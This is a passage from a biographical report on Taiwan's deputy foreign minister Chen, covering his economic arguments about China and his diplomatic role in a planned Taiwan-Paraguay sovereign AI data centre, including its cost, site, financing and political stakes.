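Chen spoke about coercion again on 13 October, after China imposed sanctions on Paraguay's technology minister and Belize's foreign minister. He told reporters that Taiwan was becoming more visible internationally and asked whether Beijing was going to sanction the whole world. 金 also reported his view that the sanctions would do nothing for the "constructive strategic stability" that China claimed to want. Chen defended Taiwan's right to conduct diplomacy as a sovereign state and did not present the case as a dispute over technology.

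He made his fullest economic argument two days later, at a lunch for 12 students from seven Latin American countries who were taking a master's course at Tamkang University. He told them that China was sending its surplus manufacturing capacity to Latin America and causing local industry to go backwards. He presumably meant that cheap Chinese goods take customers from local manufacturers, leaving countries more dependent on simpler industries. Taiwan, he said in contrast, had moved from giving aid to helping its companies expand abroad in ways that would create new industries in allied countries.

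The reported speech contains no figures for either side of the comparison. Cheap imports can hurt local factories, but they also help households and companies that need affordable equipment. To justify the contrast, Taiwan's approach would have to produce lasting local firms and skilled jobs, but Chen's example of cooperation, a technical university in Paraguay, was an education project. He also had an interest in persuading the students, since most came from countries that recognise Beijing rather than Taipei.

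報新聞 reported that he mentioned AI in this speech too, saying that new technologies such as AI and the reorganisation of supply chains made education and international partnerships important. In June he had told the US chargé d'affaires in Paraguay that Taiwan was helping with an AI computing centre there and encouraging chip companies to invest, according to 臺灣郵報. Both times he presented AI as something for Taiwan to build with its partners. His known remarks include no argument about the risks of AI, how governments should regulate it or how China might use it in a war.

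## Diplomatic work on AI and technology

The AI computing centre in Paraguay is the best-documented technology project Chen has worked on as deputy foreign minister. Both governments describe it as "sovereign AI", meaning AI computing capacity that a state hosts and controls on its own territory. Chen's known role was to inspect the site and discuss the project with Paraguayan and US officials, a month after others signed the agreement for it.

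### The agreement of 8 May 2026

Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung and his Paraguayan counterpart, Rubén Ramírez, signed a memorandum of understanding on the centre in Taipei on 8 May. Presidents Lai Ching-te and Santiago Peña watched them sign it, along with a memorandum on cybersecurity and a treaty on criminal investigations, according to *President Lai and President Santiago Peña Palacios of Paraguay hold bilateral talks* (2026), from Taiwan's Presidential Office. That account does not mention Chen. Such a memorandum usually records what governments intend to do and leaves the binding terms for later.

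Taiwan and Paraguay agreed to create Yguazú Digital, a digital entity free from "authoritarian interference", according to Taiwan Today's *Taiwan, Paraguay sign MOU on AI, cybersecurity, judicial cooperation* (2026). Each government would own half. The European Values Center's *AI Diplomacy in Action*, a commentary from a Czech think tank, adds that the proposal includes a "Digital Data Embassy" to protect the servers and their data. Such arrangements generally limit the host country's legal power over the stored data, much as diplomatic law protects an embassy's files.

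Paraguay's technology minister, Gustavo Villate, told Bloomberg that Taiwan will provide Nvidia chips and other equipment, while Paraguay will contribute government land near the capital, Asunción, as well as cheap hydropower and basic infrastructure (Parks and Lee 2026, *Taiwan Eyes $200 Million Data Center for Lone South America Ally*). AI chips need a great deal of electricity, and Paraguay has more than it uses, mainly because it shares the Itaipú dam with Brazil. It has long sold much of its surplus to Brazil, and a data centre would let it use some of that power at home.

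The sovereignty of the result is debatable. Isabel Hou, Taiwan's deputy digital minister, said in September that sovereign AI means being able to choose, replace or leave a supplier of data, computing power or models, so that important services keep running in a crisis. The machines would be in Paraguay, but Taiwan would own half of the company and the chips would come from an American designer. Paraguay would therefore share control of the centre and could not easily replace its partner.

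Taiwan's foreign ministry calls the project the world's first bilateral initiative to develop sovereign AI infrastructure. That claim depends on a narrow definition, since France and the United Arab Emirates had announced plans in February 2025 for a joint AI campus in France.

### Cost, size and progress

Parks and Lee reported for Bloomberg on 12 June 2026 that the centre would cost $200 million and have 10 megawatts of computing capacity, and that Paraguay hoped to open it by the end of 2027. La República's *Taiwán ayudará a financiar centro de datos IA de US$200 millones* (2026) gives the same figures, but it is not independent confirmation because the Colombian newspaper was running Bloomberg's story. Neither of the two official Taiwanese accounts of the signing includes a cost, a capacity or an opening date. La Nación's *Paraguay y Taiwán fortalecen su alianza para desarrollar infraestructura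 de IA* (2026) supports the capacity figure, describing a first stage of 10 megawatts in September, but Bloomberg is the only source for the cost.

Ten megawatts measures electrical power, not computing speed. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws very roughly 120 kilowatts, so the first stage could run about 80 such racks. This is modest for an AI data centre. Google is spending $850 million on one in Uruguay, according to Parks and Lee.

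Much larger figures for the project refer to a later stage. *Trusted Technology*, an article in the US military's Southern Command magazine, Diálogo Américas, cites a Paraguayan newspaper's projection of 1,000 megawatts in the final phase. At the first stage's cost per megawatt, that would cost $20 billion. Villate told Bloomberg that the joint company would expand the centre with private investors, and an expansion on that scale would be impossible without them.

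The project was still at an early stage in the autumn. Hou visited the planned site and a nearby substation in September, according to *數發部次長侯宜秀應邀出席台巴科技論壇 分享AI時代國家數位競爭力布局* (謝, 2026). Later that month Peña discussed progress in New York with Yun Lin Huang, secretary general of the International Cooperation and Development Fund (TaiwanICDF), which runs much of Taiwan's foreign aid. La Nación's *Peña invita a empresa taiwanesa a sumarse al proyecto Yguazú Digital* (2026) reported that Peña announced on 1 October that he had invited the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn to join. Foxconn is not known to have accepted.

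Paraguay's government had also planned a law to create the joint company. A second planned law would set rules for AI data centres in general, including tax benefits and limits on energy and water use, according to InfoNegocios' *Marco legal para data centers* (2026). There are no known reports that either has become law or that construction has begun. As of December 2026, with about 13 months left, the target of opening by the end of 2027 looks optimistic.

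A separate, private data centre could open first. The US company Crusoe and a local partner, Araico, plan to start running it in Paraguay in mid-2027, according to ABC Color's *La 'fábrica de IA' Crusoe construirá en Paraguay un centro de datos* (2026). The centre will also use power from Itaipú, so the two projects are easy to confuse.

### Chen's visit in June

Chen was in Paraguay from 14 to 19 June. On the Monday he inspected a project using 30 electric buses that Taiwan had donated to Asunción, according to *MOFA No.2 Chen in Paraguay to inspect Taiwan-funded projects* (Yeh, 2026). His programme also included a technology park and a health information system used by more than 1,000 public health facilities. He met Ramírez to discuss future cooperation.

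On Wednesday 17 June, Chen toured the Itaipú dam with Paraguay's deputy foreign minister, Víctor Verdún, and Taiwan's ambassador. Its technical director explained how it generates power. The ambassador and officials from Villate's ministry also accompanied Chen to the site of the future data centre, according to La Nación's *Vicecanciller taiwanés visitó la futura sede del Data Center Binacional de IA* (2026).

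La Nación dates the site visit to Monday, but Focus Taiwan puts it on Thursday 18 June. Thursday is more likely, because Yeh's report that day still listed the site as a place Chen had yet to see. Chen looked at the terrain, power distribution and flood control. All three affect whether a data centre can run safely, since even a short power failure or a little water can damage equipment or interrupt long computing jobs. There is no sign that Chen chose the site or set its technical requirements.

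He also met Villate on 18 June to discuss the centre's progress. Chen said that cooperation on AI would create jobs for young Paraguayans and strengthen economic growth, according to CNA's *陳明祺會晤巴拉圭資通訊科技部長 共商AI合作* (2026). But data centres need few staff once they are running. Most of the jobs would have to come from companies that used the computing power, which would need a reason to employ people in Paraguay instead of renting the centre's machines remotely from abroad.

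#### Talks with the United States

Chen had met Robert Alter, the US chargé d'affaires, who runs the embassy when there is no ambassador, on Tuesday 16 June. Chen argued that Taiwan and the United States both wanted Paraguay to develop over the long term and could achieve more if their work there was complementary (Chao, 2026, *Taiwan, U.S. discuss expanding cooperation in Paraguay*). He also described strengthening Paraguay's democracy as a shared aim, according to 臺灣郵報.

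Alter raised the points about security. He said AI computing, 5G and smart transport all required cybersecurity and trained workers. He also said the United States would keep helping Paraguay with its cyber defences, and he wanted Washington and Taipei to help Paraguay work with "trusted partners". He did not name any companies or countries in the published account, but in US policy the phrase usually means suppliers outside Beijing's influence. Diálogo Américas connects such partnerships with worries about dependence on Chinese technology.

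This meeting is the clearest case of Chen working on economic security as a diplomat, although Alter, rather than Chen, argued for trusted suppliers. Both reports of the meeting rely on a press release from Taiwan's foreign ministry, so they give the ministry's version of what Alter said.

The meeting could also have mattered for the centre's finances. Villate had just told Bloomberg that both governments were discussing financing with the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government agency that invests in poorer countries. Neither report of Chen's talks mentions a loan, so it is unclear whether he raised the subject.

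### Why Taiwan backs the project

Paraguay is the only country in South America that has diplomatic relations with Taiwan. Beijing does not allow countries to recognise both governments, so if Paraguay switched recognition to Beijing, Taiwan would lose its last embassy on the continent. It would also lose a government that speaks up for it internationally. During his May visit, Peña called Taiwan's exclusion from the United Nations an injustice and condemned Chinese military exercises around the island.

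Parks and Lee write that Paraguayan officials have long complained that recognising Taiwan brings few concrete benefits, while Latin American countries that cut ties with Taiwan received billions in Chinese investment. Some Paraguayan politicians and business groups want closer ties with China. Taiwan has responded partly by increasing its annual imports of Paraguayan goods from $21 million to $343 million over a decade. At the May meeting, Lai also announced that Taiwan would open its market to Paraguayan poultry.

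Taiwan cannot match China's total spending, but its companies make many of the world's most advanced chips and AI servers. Unlike beef and pork sales, a data centre uses that strength and can give an ally a project that looks modern and would be hard for a country of its size to organise alone. Evan Ellis, a Latin America specialist at the US Army War College, told Bloomberg that the centre would show Taiwan could help a partner in a "modern, sophisticated way".

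### Money, customers and skills

The strongest doubts are about who will pay for the centre and who will use it. The reported talks with the US agency are not a commitment. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that TaiwanICDF had approached Google, Microsoft and Amazon about investing or buying computing capacity. If the companies decline, the governments could be looking for customers while their expensive chips lose value each year.

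Both governments have answered mainly by pointing to Paraguay's advantages. At a technology forum in September, Ambassador Iván Lee cited the country's clean energy and young talent (Riveros, 2026, *Taiwán destaca capacidades de Paraguay para desarrollo de la inteligencia artificial*). Crusoe's decision gives the energy argument some commercial support, because a private company has no diplomatic reason to build in Paraguay. It also means Yguazú Digital may have to compete for customers with a more experienced operator.

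It is harder to show that Paraguay has enough skilled workers. The European Values Center reports warnings from Paraguay's AI sector that the country has too few engineers, researchers and specialists, and that the centre could depend on foreign staff. The governments' response is the Taiwan-Paraguay Polytechnic University. Chen visited its temporary campus in June and told foreign media that Taiwan would deepen cooperation in higher education, according to CNA. 謝 reports that the university has taught about 700 students, about 300 of whom have graduated. That could be enough to staff a 10-megawatt centre, but it is a small base for a national AI industry.

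A data centre with imported chips, foreign engineers and overseas customers would be even more of a "fortress in the air" than the Taiwanese factories Chen studied in China, though he has not made this comparison in any known remarks. To avoid that outcome, Paraguay would need local companies and researchers who can afford to use the machines.

Critics have also raised concerns about Paraguay's energy sovereignty. This objection seems weak for the first stage, since 10 megawatts is a tiny fraction of the roughly 7,000 megawatts in Paraguay's half-share of Itaipú. A 1,000-megawatt centre would use a seventh of that share day and night, and homes and factories might then have to compete with it for cheap power. The planned limits on energy use therefore matter much more for the expansion than for the centre Chen inspected.

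The project is openly political. Lai presented the May agreements as a response to expanding authoritarianism, and Parks and Lee write that the investment helps Peña justify ties with Taiwan. The centre could still be useful to Paraguay, but its political purpose gives Taiwan a reason to accept poor commercial returns and creates a risk that ordinary investors would not face. Paraguay is due to elect a new president in 2028, months after the planned opening. If the winner recognised Beijing, Taiwan would own half of a data centre in a country with which it had no diplomatic relations.

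### Cooperation with the digital ministry

Chen and Hou both attended the first joint meeting between Taiwan's foreign and digital ministries, whose agenda included helping allies build AI infrastructure. Lin Chia-lung and the digital minister, Lin Yi-jing, led the meeting, according to *Connecting with the World Through Digital Capabilities*, an undated announcement from the Ministry of Digital Affairs.

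The ministers agreed to deepen cooperation with the United States on the AI supply chain. They planned to use an existing forum, the Taiwan-US Economic Prosperity Partnership Dialogue, to work on training AI specialists, protecting supply chains from cyberattacks and collecting text in traditional Chinese for language models. Such text would help models handle the written Chinese used in Taiwan, which differs from the simplified form used in China.

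The announcement lists Chen only as a participant and attributes no proposal to him. No record has surfaced of him leading Taiwan's side in the dialogue with Washington or in any other formal economic negotiation.
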